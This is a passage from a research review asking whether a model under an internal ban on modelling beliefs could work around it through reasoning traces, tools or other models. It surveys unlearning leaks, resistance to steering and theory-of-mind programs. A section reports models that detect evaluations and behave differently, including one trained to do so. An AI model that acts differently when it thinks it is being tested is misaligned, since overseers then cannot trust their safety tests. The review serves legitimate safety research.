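A ban might also stop the model from writing about a belief but not from using what is written, or the reverse. If the model can't write the sentence about Noor but can use it, supplying the sentence from another source restores the ability. If it can write the sentence but not use it, the trace may describe Noor's belief correctly while the answer doesn't reflect it. No published experiment seems to have separated these cases for beliefs, although researchers have suppressed factual knowledge in models that still reason in text.

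### Beliefs in the network and beliefs in the prompt

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared how strongly a written belief and the same belief inside the network affect what a model does. Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played three kinds of game in which something important was hidden.

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and a table of payoffs determines their points. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate from past rounds.
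- In a simplified form of poker with three players and twenty cards, each player holds one secret card.
- In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. The players take turns to give a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game theorist's sense, for an estimate of a hidden variable. They trained linear probes to read these variables from the model's activations just before it chose its move. Guessing an opponent's card doesn't require representing a mind, though the opponent's strategy is closer to an intention. None of these comparisons involves a false belief like Noor's about the milk, so the results apply to her case only by analogy.

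Sobotka and colleagues compared the probes' readings with the models' answers to direct questions about five hidden variables: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone), the opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. The probes were more accurate for all but the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

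The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the probe for the opponent's strategy learned from about 2,600 games labelled with the correct answers, while the model had to answer without any such practice. But a similar predictor trained on the raw facts of the game did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the network must have done some of that inference itself.

The models gave these answers without reasoning first. When Sobotka and colleagues ran the same questions on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could use a scratchpad, the stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every case. The scratchpad helped most when the answer took several steps. When the models had to estimate a separate strategy for the opponent in each of two types of round, instead of a single strategy, the open models without a scratchpad became less accurate, while the models with one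 became more accurate, apparently because they could use the extra evidence. A model banned from modelling other minds might therefore state much more accurate beliefs if it could write out its reasoning before answering. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't compare the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude with their internal ones, because the companies don't give outsiders access to the activations.

They then tested how beliefs affect moves. Steering the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play closer to a suitable response to that strategy in around 70% of matrix games, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss had almost no effect. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did. It also partly corrected Llama's bias towards whichever action was labelled A, even when its internal belief supported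 B.

However, the written beliefs didn't reliably earn the models more points, even where there was room to improve. In the matrix games, choosing the best reply to the belief the probe had read would have beaten the models' own play about 95% of the time. The models had useful information both internally and in the prompt, but often failed to act on it.

Text influenced behaviour more than the matching activations did, which is encouraging for the written route. But in this experiment the researchers took the belief from an intact network and wrote it down for the model. A model under an internal ban would have to produce the belief itself, then read it with a network in which the ban was still active. The disappointing payoffs also suggest that a written belief about Noor might change a model's prediction without making it correct.

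Writing a prediction has improved play elsewhere. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game where two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. People usually end up taking turns. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate, yet it kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it coordinated significantly better. Putting the prediction into words just before the decision helped GPT-4 use information it already had.

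### Do reasoning traces help with questions about minds?

If writing can replace a missing belief representation, it should at least help models whose representations are intact. Two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether it helps.

Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models did not consistently do better on questions about mental states. They compared five reasoning models with four that answer more directly, using three benchmarks. ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states, ToMATO has questions about characters in conversations, and HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dee thinks the pumpkin is?" The reasoning models did better than the others on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and their results on HiToM were mixed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% on HiToM, against 69.4% for DeepSeek's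 non-reasoning model V3.

On first-order questions in HiToM, every reasoning model beat its counterpart, but several fell far behind on fourth-order questions. The averages don't show this difference. It matters here because Noor's story involves one person's belief about a pitcher, which makes it a first-order question.

| Without and with reasoning | First-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 69.2% → 91.2% | 38.3% → 46.7% |
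| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 69.2% → 73.1% | 38.3% → 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 65.0% → 76.2% | 60.8% → 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 66.7% → 67.9% | 36.7% → 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 62.9% → 77.5% | 40.4% → 44.6% |

Only the Qwen rows compare the same weights with reasoning switched off and on. The other pairs differ in more than their reasoning.

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy on hard questions of this kind. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 clustered among its longest responses, at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. When Gong and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at a fixed length and made the model answer, its score rose from 48.1% to as much as 70.6%.

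A limit on response length may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Some of the longest responses may have been wrong because the model reached the cap before giving an answer. The cap would also explain why forcing an early answer helped so much, and why higher effort hurt most on the questions that call for the longest reasoning. It doesn't easily explain why R1 also improved from 54.9% to 69.1% when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. When options were given, the reasoning models tended to look for reasons to pick one instead of working through the story.

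Short reasoning helped even in this study. A prompt to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's, with its built-in reasoning off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. Van Duijn and colleagues, reviewing this work alongside thought-tracing, conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its length. A table of who saw what is both short and structured, so the results that look worst for reasoning models are weak evidence against using one.

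De Haan and colleagues report more favourable results. They gave established psychological tests to several models, including Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. Both versions of Claude passed all the Sally-Anne stories. On a test about the interlinked beliefs of several characters, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. The gap was largest on new stories designed to mislead models through small changes to familiar tests. Claude earned 10 of 14 points on these with reasoning and 7 without.

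In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box and written the label. De Haan and colleagues take such cases to show that the model already had the ability and needed help finding the right path to the answer. But the follow-up question may have hinted that the first answer was wrong, as Claude began its reply by agreeing that the researchers were right to question it.

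These tests were small, and the two versions were graded differently. For models that displayed their reasoning, de Haan and colleagues graded the trace as the explanation, while the other models had to give an explanation afterwards. To support their case, they also cited Kim and colleagues' benchmark scores, in which reasoning models mostly beat ordinary ones, but they left out the rows for ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. On FANToM, which asks what each person in a group conversation knows, that prompt did as much for GPT-4o as specialised training did for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o answered every question about a conversation correctly 11.1% of the time without reasoning and 40.7% with the prompt, compared with 37.9% for R1.

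On ParaphrasedToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview answered all of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, apparently because it expected characters to be mistaken whether they were or not. Claude made a similar error in the story about the flower, where its reasoning described the problem as a classic false-belief task. A model that was banned from representing beliefs internally and relied on its written notes could pass every test in which something is swapped out of a character's sight, and still be wrong about Noor whenever she was paying attention.

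The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that some reasoning helps with simple questions about beliefs, and neither found that reasoning gives a model a new ability. De Haan and colleagues' account is the less promising of the two for a model under an internal ban. If writing mainly makes an existing ability more reliable, it may not help a model that has lost the ability. Gong and colleagues' results leave more room for a workaround, because the writing that helped was short and could follow a fixed procedure. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so their scores probably understate what a current model could do with written reasoning.

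Nested beliefs would be harder to handle this way. To find where Noor thinks the customer thinks the oat milk is, a model must keep only the events that Noor saw, and then only those she saw the customer see. A fourth-order question needs four filters, and a mistake in any one can make the answer wrong. If a model applied each filter correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time.

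## What has happened when something was suppressed inside a model that still reasons in text?

No published experiment seems to have suppressed a model's representations of other people's beliefs and then let the model reason in writing. In similar experiments, researchers have made reasoning models forget facts, pushed models off topic while they were writing, and weakened the internal signal that a test is under way. The written route works only if the model can write down Noor's belief and then use it. These experiments give evidence about each step only by analogy.

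### Forgotten facts in the reasoning trace

Machine unlearning means training a finished model to act as if it had never seen certain data, such as someone's private details or information useful for building weapons. Developers choose a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$, then adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

The first term falls as the model unlearns the forget set, the second stays low as long as the model behaves normally on everything else, and $\gamma$ balances the two.

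The method most like an internal ban is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations instead of answers. If $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads a text $x$, and $\theta_o$ for the original weights, RMU uses

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_o}(x) \rVert^2,$$

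where $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Training pushes the representation of forbidden material towards noise and tries to leave everything else as it was.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to small reasoning models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the final answers became much less accurate, as intended. They then had another model, o3-mini, sort the reasoning traces into four categories:

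- C1: the trace is irrelevant to the question.
- C2: it adds facts or inferences relevant to the sensitive question or answer.
- C3: it correctly rules out at least one wrong option.
- C4: it points to the correct answer or supports it.

Only category C1 counts as success. After RMU, 19.7% of the reasoning traces from an eight-billion-parameter model fell into the other three categories. In one example, the trace still contained cues that option B was probably right, although the model no longer gave the correct final answer after unlearning.

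The 19.7% figure covers a wide range of cases. A general remark about biology could count as C2, and a model with no knowledge of the subject can sometimes rule out an option by luck. In the example about option B, the model also wrote something useful but didn't use it, and the written route requires both.

A forgotten fact also differs from Noor's belief in its source. The model has to get the fact from its weights, so a leak shows that some of the fact survived there. But the model can work out Noor's belief from the story in its prompt, even if its weights contain nothing about her. A belief should therefore be easier to recover in writing than a fact, provided the model can still follow the story.

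That condition may fail because unlearning can damage reasoning itself. RMU made the models worse at difficult mathematics and science questions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid the forget set's answers, reduced one model's score to zero on all three benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used.

Leaks are less surprising when a method targets only the model's answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that a model's hidden representations can retain knowledge that its outputs no longer reveal. It proposes training against a probe, much like the penalty on a belief probe described earlier. This outperformed existing methods when attackers tried to retrain the model or trick it into answering. So training against a probe may remove more information than training on outputs does, even though it can push some into places the probe doesn't read.

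How well a model seems to have forgotten also depends on the question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct questions with ones that reach the same fact through several steps of reasoning. For instance, they asked which continent a person's country of citizenship is in, instead of asking for the country. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU reduced accuracy on direct questions by 22% relative to its original level. The reduction was 88% for questions that combined several conditions, but only 11% for questions that worked backwards from a negated consequence. A ban that blocks "What does Noor think is in the pitcher?" might therefore be much more or less effective at blocking "Will she start again with a fresh pitcher?"

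### Cleaning the trace as well

Wang and colleagues responded with a method, R²MU, that also pushes the activations for sensitive reasoning steps towards random vectors. It keeps the activations for worked reasoning examples close to their original values to protect the model's general ability to reason. They report much less leakage in the traces and good performance on reasoning benchmarks.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on questions about fictional authors. The model's reasoning collapsed on 95–100% of the prompts about authors it was supposed to forget. In the paper's example, it kept repeating fragments and never reached an answer. Methods of this kind are sensitive to the choice of layer and other settings, so better tuning might have prevented some of the damage. If an internal ban on modelling beliefs had the same effect, it would stop the model from reasoning in writing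 about Noor's mind, but it would also make the model useless for any question that mentioned what she thought.

A gentler approach is to train the model to reason its way to a different answer. In *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), the model invents a false answer to each forbidden question and then writes plausible reasoning that leads to it. Several rounds of training teach the model to prefer this reasoning to its current reasoning. Li, Chen and Ding report that this completely removed the target knowledge from both traces and answers while preserving reasoning ability. Applied to beliefs, though, the method might train a model to conclude falsely that Noor knows about the almond milk. The model would still be modelling her mind, and a ban on mind-modelling is meant to prevent inaccurate modelling too.

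Maccoby and Wang's own method doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace for leaks, using the prompt and up to two preceding sentences as context. When it finds a leak, the system cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts a learned list of numbers that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the classifier finds no more leaks or the system reaches a set limit. The method stopped every leak in the answers and nearly every leak in the traces, with no collapses.

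REDaCT is in effect an external ban. Its success is encouraging, but its classifier learned to recognise facts about a fixed list of invented authors. A classifier used to ban mind-modelling would have to recognise beliefs about anyone, including people who first appear in the current prompt.

### Does the written text affect the answer?

A forbidden fact may appear in a trace without contributing to the answer. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested this by trying to make a model unlearn Elon Musk. His name kept appearing in the reasoning long after the model's direct answers had deteriorated. It became less common only when the model was breaking down in general. The researchers also selected 50 cases that a reasoning model had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the subject's name in its thinking. Accuracy on the corresponding questions fell from 100% to 63%.

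So writing the name probably helped. The size of the effect is less certain, because the test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, and it might have missed some of them on a second attempt anyway. The instruction could also have distracted the model. The model still answered most of the questions correctly, which suggests that it could often answer using a description of the person or without any written clue. A ban on particular words about Noor's mind could fail in the same way.

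Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this kind of measurement in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They taught a small reasoning model the biographies of 60 invented authors, each containing a distinctive phrase, and the model learned to restate the biography in its trace before answering. They then used NPO to make it forget the biographies, but applied the training only to the answer. When they gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase, the full phrase appeared in 83% of traces and 60% of answers.

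Li, Fan and Zhuang tested whether the weights still held the phrases and checking only the answers had missed this. They kept the weights fixed and changed the trace. The phrase appeared in only 37% of answers when they replaced the trace with a short neutral opening, and in 20% when they left it empty. The model's own trace was apparently helping it produce the phrase.

Repeating the training with a different random seed reversed the effect. The phrase now appeared in every answer with the neutral opening and in 98% of answers with the empty trace. On another model, the measured leakage into the trace was only 8%, mainly because most responses lacked the marker that closes the trace, so the scoring program treated their traces as empty. Even in the first run, most of the apparent forgetting was superficial. In 86% of the cases where the phrase appeared in the trace but not the answer, the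 answer only repeated the supplied opening words.

These results mean that researchers can't tell from the gap between trace and answer alone whether the weights still hold the information or the text is restoring it. Trace leaks could still be important. An experiment on Noor's belief would need several training runs and a way to swap traces while keeping the weights fixed.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) has the closest existing design to the missing belief experiment, though it studied factual recall. Models partly rely on different weights to retrieve the same fact for different tasks. The researchers disabled the weights tied to one task, then compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. They expected written reasoning to recover some of the lost accuracy by reaching the fact through weights tied to other tasks. Their results supported the idea that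 written reasoning draws on several stored versions of a fact.

If beliefs work the same way, engineers who use direct questions to locate a belief representation may miss others that the model uses when it reasons at length. Longer reasoning would also be more vulnerable to damage, because it draws on more parts of the network and damage to any of them can impair it.

### Recovering from steering in words

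Steering is a better test than unlearning of whether written text helps while the interference is still active. Unlearning happens before the model starts to write, but steering can continue throughout the response, as an internal ban might.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and, at every token, added a direction associated with body positions to its activations. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, though the second still contained an odd reference to a law of optics.

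Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of its steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models restarted and improved less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in any of 7,892 responses without steering. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without saying so.

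The researchers first tested whether noticing the mistake required some internal sense of being steered. They had the same model continue the off-topic openings of steered responses, this time without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half with steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made recovery harder.

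This kind of error detection may not help with Noor. A paragraph about body positions is obviously a bad answer to a question about probability, but "Noor thinks it's almond milk" is a sensible sentence, and a model that cannot track her belief may not detect an error in it.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a further control that is more relevant to the written route. They kept the steering on and compared the relevance scores of three kinds of text. Responses with nothing written beforehand scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic passage from the unsteered model scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5.

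The rise from 8.7 to 30.4 shows that suitable text can partly counteract an internal intervention while it is still active. The further rise to 54.5 is harder to interpret. The model's own correction may be especially useful context, or restarting may engage other mechanisms in the network. Selection may also explain some of the rise, because McKenzie and colleagues count a restart as a recovery only if it led to a better attempt.

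There is some evidence that internal mechanisms contribute to self-correction. Disabling 26 features associated with it reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling random features caused no such fall. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself wandering had a much larger effect, raising successful recoveries to 14.8%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. A model trained to write tables of who saw what might similarly learn the format without learning to use the tables well.

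The main weakness of the analogy is that this steering added an irrelevant topic, whereas an internal ban takes away something the model needs. To explain probability, the steered model only had to ignore the distraction. Recovering from a ban is probably harder, and even recovery from steering was rare without a prompt.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and behave better as a result, which makes safety tests less reliable. Researchers have tried to prevent this by suppressing the internal signal for that recognition. Their results are the best evidence here that a model can't easily get around such suppression by reasoning in writing.

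In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently during evaluations. Some of the training documents stated that the model uses Python type hints (optional labels in code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Others stated that a particular cue always means the model is being tested. Further training reinforced this behaviour, and the model then wrote type hints more often in test settings.

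Hua and colleagues then steered the model with a direction taken from it before any of this training. They report that the model then behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained the cue it needed to recognise the test.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), an earlier study, examined the reasoning traces themselves. The researchers trained probes on passages in which models did or did not wonder whether they were being tested. They then found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction and shifted them away from it. The table shows the share of responses whose traces showed awareness of a test, on harmful requests that the researchers wrote to prompt such suspicions.

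| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 17.7% | 0.81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.9% | 6.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.7% | 0.94% |

On a separate set of harmful requests, the figure fell to zero for all three models. So the internal change also removed most of the written reasoning about tests, even though the models could write anything and the clues were still in the prompt. Conversely, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering three open reasoning models towards awareness of being tested made them mention it more, by an amount that varied by model.

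The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in whether the models carried out the requests in either of these two sets. In a third set, which involved tool use, the effects varied by model, and suppressing awareness doubled how often Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks that seemed real. They trained their probes on passages that mentioned testing, so the edit may partly have suppressed the words and left some of the awareness in place.

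Whether these results apply to Noor depends on how closely awareness of a test resembles a belief about another mind. Some test awareness is mind-modelling by definition. One trace in Abdelnabi and Salem's study contains the suggestion that the user may be testing the model's compliance, which attributes an intention to the user. Other traces contain only the remark that a web address looks fake, which is a fact about the prompt. The same edit reduced both kinds of remark, although in Qwen3 it reduced remarks about fake settings much less. Hua and colleagues' cue could also work as a simple signal unrelated to anyone's intentions.

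Even when a model attributes an intention to the user, it doesn't have to keep a false belief separate from the facts, which it must do for Noor. More importantly, nobody asked these models whether they were being tested. They could answer every request without considering that possibility, so they had little reason to work around the suppression. Asking what Noor thinks is in the pitcher gives a model a direct reason to work it out. The steering results show that suppression can carry over into the text when the suppressed thought is optional, but suppression might be less effective when the task requires that thought.

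Text can also have a stronger effect than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a special marker in situations that look like tests. A sentence in its instructions saying it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, while adding directions to its activations worked less well. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that written beliefs influenced models' moves in games more than steering did. In both cases, though, the researchers wrote the sentence for the model.

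### The missing experiment

The most direct test would compare a model with and without an internal ban, and have each version answer questions about false beliefs both directly and after writing a reasoning trace. If $A$ is accuracy on those questions, the extra benefit of writing under the ban is

$$I = (A_{\text{ban, trace}} - A_{\text{ban, direct}}) - (A_{\text{intact, trace}} - A_{\text{intact, direct}}).$$

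Suppose writing raises the intact model's accuracy from 80% to 90% and the banned model's from 40% to 85%. Then $I$ is 35 percentage points. The stories must be hard enough that the intact model makes mistakes when it answers directly. If it already scored 99%, writing could hardly raise its score, and $I$ would look large for that reason alone.

The experiment also needs questions about outdated information that isn't a belief. Psychologists use false-photograph tasks for this. In Noor's café, a camera might photograph a carton of oat milk on the counter before a coworker replaces it with almond milk, and the model is asked which carton appears in the photograph. As with Noor's belief, the answer differs from the present facts, but it doesn't depend on anyone's mind. If a ban affects answers about beliefs and photographs equally, it is probably removing the ability to keep track of old information.

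In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of 20 models that respond more to questions about minds than to controls, including one about an out-of-date printed bus timetable. Disabling these parts lowered performance on theory-of-mind questions, but the drop was only modestly larger than when they disabled the same number of the least responsive parts. The models also got worse at tracking objects through a story. The researchers read the answers from the probabilities the models gave to each option, so the models could not reason in writing.

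In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories to find theory-of-mind units in 11 language models. Disabling those units lowered theory-of-mind scores no more than disabling random units did, and disabling units found with arithmetic problems lowered them more. Before testing whether written reasoning gets around a ban, researchers would therefore need to show that the ban lowers the accuracy of direct answers about beliefs much more than an equally large random change does.

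Engineers have better targets than these. One is the belief router that Steele and colleagues removed in OLMo-2-7B. Others are attention heads in small Pythia and OLMo models that matter for attributing beliefs to other people. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for studying how models work that located these heads, and masking them disrupted that ability.

With a suitable ban, the main outcomes would mean the following.

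| Direct answers under the ban | With a reasoning trace | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs fail, photographs don't | Beliefs recover | The written route works against this ban |
| Beliefs fail, photographs don't | Beliefs still fail | The ban extends to written reasoning, at least without outside help |
| Both fail | Both recover | Writing makes up for a general loss, which needn't involve minds |
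| Both fail | Both still fail | The ban does too much damage for a fair test |
| Neither fails | Either result | The ban didn't remove anything the model needed |

If the model with the ban still gets beliefs wrong when it reasons in text, researchers could give it a trace written by the intact model to find out whether it can't write the belief or can't use it. They could also repeat the test with "last contents Noor saw: oat milk" in place of "Noor thinks it's oat milk" to see whether the wording matters.

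A recovery in accuracy needs checking too. A trace gives the network extra passes as well as extra words, so a control condition should replace the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. If accuracy stays high, the model may be working out the belief internally during those passes. The stories should also include versions in which Noor sees the swap, as in Gandhi and colleagues' test. The ban has to stay active while the model writes and answers, because if it applies only while the model reads the story, the model can work out the belief afterwards with an intact network.

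This could be tested on an open model that isn't especially large. The reasoning models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* included two open versions of Olmo 3, a later generation of the family in which Steele and colleagues found their router. Someone would have to find the router again in one of those models, remove it, and ask the model about Noor.

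## Can tools, stored notes or other models do the mind-modelling instead?

If a ban also stopped a model from using beliefs in its own reasoning trace, the model could still try to answer the question about Noor by running a program, reading a stored record or querying another model. Researchers have built working versions of all three, mostly to make language models better at understanding people. Nobody seems to have tried them on a model under an internal ban, so they are evidence about a workaround only by analogy.

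### A graph of who believes what

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues built SymbolicToM, an early example, for models that often failed false-belief tasks (*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, 2023). The program keeps one graph of the real situation, one of each character's beliefs, and more for what each character thinks the others believe. The nodes are people, objects and places, and the edges are relations such as "is in". With $n$ characters and beliefs nested up to $m$ deep, it needs $n^m$ graphs.

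Suppose Noor goes to the storeroom before her coworker swaps the milk, instead of being busy nearby. The program reads the story one sentence at a time and applies the same steps to each.

1. It finds any facts in the real-situation graph that the new sentence contradicts.
2. It asks a language model what situation results from the action, such as "the pitcher contains almond milk", and adds the answer to the graph.
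3. It lists the witnesses, meaning every character whom the graph connects to the new fact. In practice, this is everyone in the same room.
4. It deletes the contradicted facts. Because it does this last, the coworker counts as having seen Noor leave.
5. It updates the witnesses' graphs. The graph of what the coworker thinks Noor believes changes only if both of them are witnesses.

| Event | Witnesses | Real contents | Noor's graph | Coworker's graph | Coworker's graph of Noor |
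|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor fills the pitcher | both | oat | oat | oat | oat |
| Noor goes to the storeroom | both | oat | oat | oat | oat |
| Coworker swaps the milk | coworker | almond | oat | almond | oat |

To answer "What does Noor think is in the pitcher?", the program selects Noor's graph and reduces the question to "What is in the pitcher?" It then gives a language model this question and only the story sentences that the graph represents. This is the perspective-taking method, except that a program rather than the network works out what Noor missed.

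Sclar and colleagues tested the program on ToMi, a set of stories in the style of Sally and Anne. They first corrected some mislabelled questions and added sentences saying where each container was. The table shows accuracy without and with the program on 100 questions of each type. Second-order questions ask what one character thinks another believes.

| Model | First-order false belief | Second-order false belief | What is really true |
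|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 25% → 96% | 26% → 90% | 86% → 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% → 95% | 9% → 87% | 100% → 98% |
| GPT-4 | 73% → 94% | 64% → 89% | 100% → 94% |
| LLaMA-13B | 67% → 86% | 77% → 62% | 48% → 87% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 67% → 95% | 39% → 90% | 63% → 13% |

Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on questions about reality collapsed because the shortened stories often mention only one container, and the model then tended to name the room instead. The program handled nested beliefs well, though they are hard to track in writing. With it, GPT-4's accuracy on third-order questions about stories with three characters rose from 26% to 100%.

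But the program would probably fail on Noor's original story. She is in the café when the coworker swaps the milk, so the rule about rooms would count her as a witness and change her graph to almond milk. Sclar and colleagues acknowledged that being somewhere doesn't mean seeing everything that happens there. They suggested asking a language model whether the person witnessed the event, but then the network would again be doing the hardest step.

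*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026), a recent successor, shows how much depends on this step. It combines a program that tracks observations, beliefs, goals and actions with a language model that helps to interpret the story and check the result. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on ToMi from 79.7% to 100%. Without a language model, the program still scored 100% on ToMi, but only 6.75% on BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the program presumably gave no usable answer to most of the questions. Even the perfect score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had refined the rules using the test stories, though not the answers.

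A program can do all of the mind-modelling when a story spells out who was in which room, but if the story says only that Noor was busy, something else has to judge whether a busy barista would notice. The program scored 95.4% on BigToM with Qwen3-32B's help, but Qwen3-32B scored 88.5% by itself, so most of the ability was already in the model.

Keeping the records in a program also worked better than keeping them in text. When Qian, Liu and Ji told models to organise their own reasoning around what each person observed, believed and wanted, GPT-5.4 averaged 77.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 95.6% with the program. The much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 37.8% with its own written records, 51.9% when it answered directly and 93.9% with the program. A weak or damaged model might therefore gain more from a tool than from its reasoning trace.

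### Working backwards with probabilities

A program can also infer beliefs and goals from what someone does, as thought-tracing does in writing. The standard method, Bayesian inverse planning, starts with a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions and runs it in reverse. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *AutoToM* (2025), one version of the calculation is

$$P(b_t \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \sum_{b_{t-1},\, o_t,\, g} P(a_t \mid b_t, g)\, P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)\, P(o_t \mid s_t)\, P(b_{t-1})\, P(g).$$

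Here $s_t$ is the real situation, $o_t$ is what the person observes of it, $b_t$ is the resulting belief, $g$ is the goal and $a_t$ is the action. The sum covers every combination of earlier belief, observation and goal that the program evaluates.

Suppose we know that the pitcher holds almond milk, and we see Noor pour it for the customer who ordered oat. We think there was an even chance that she noticed the swap, and that she would pour with 95% probability if she believed it was oat milk and 5% if she knew it was almond. The probability that she believes it is oat milk is then 95%. If we add a 10% chance that she doesn't care about the order and would pour either milk with 95% probability, the figure falls to 87%.

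In AutoToM, a language model generates possible beliefs and goals and estimates each probability, and ordinary code combines the probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. If the model under the ban had to supply these estimates, it would still need to predict what Noor would do if she held a given belief. A ban only on deriving beliefs would still allow this, but a broader ban might not.

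The program can also start modelling minds without an instruction to do so. AutoToM begins with a simple model of a person and adds variables such as beliefs or goals if they improve the score

$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the cost of each one. Someone could ask only what Noor will do next, and the program might add her beliefs because they make the prediction more certain. Yudkowsky's worry that a whitelist could fail without anything aiming to evade it applies directly to a tool like this.

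### People as computer code

Some programs for modelling people contain obvious mental terms. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo, a programming language with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A memo program about Noor would be easy to recognise in a log. But a programmer could write the same calculation in Python with variables called `x` and `y`.

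Chandra and colleagues also propose describing different theories of mind as different languages, including one for a young child who can't represent false beliefs. Such a language would suit a behaviourist genie with a few approved mind-models, because no program written in it could represent Noor's false beliefs. This would help only if the genie couldn't use a general-purpose language such as Python to represent them instead.

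Other programs predict people without any explicit beliefs or goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Jha, Huang and colleagues gave a language model a record of someone's actions and had it write many short Python programs that might produce them. Their method, ROTE, weights each program $\lambda$ by

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda),$$

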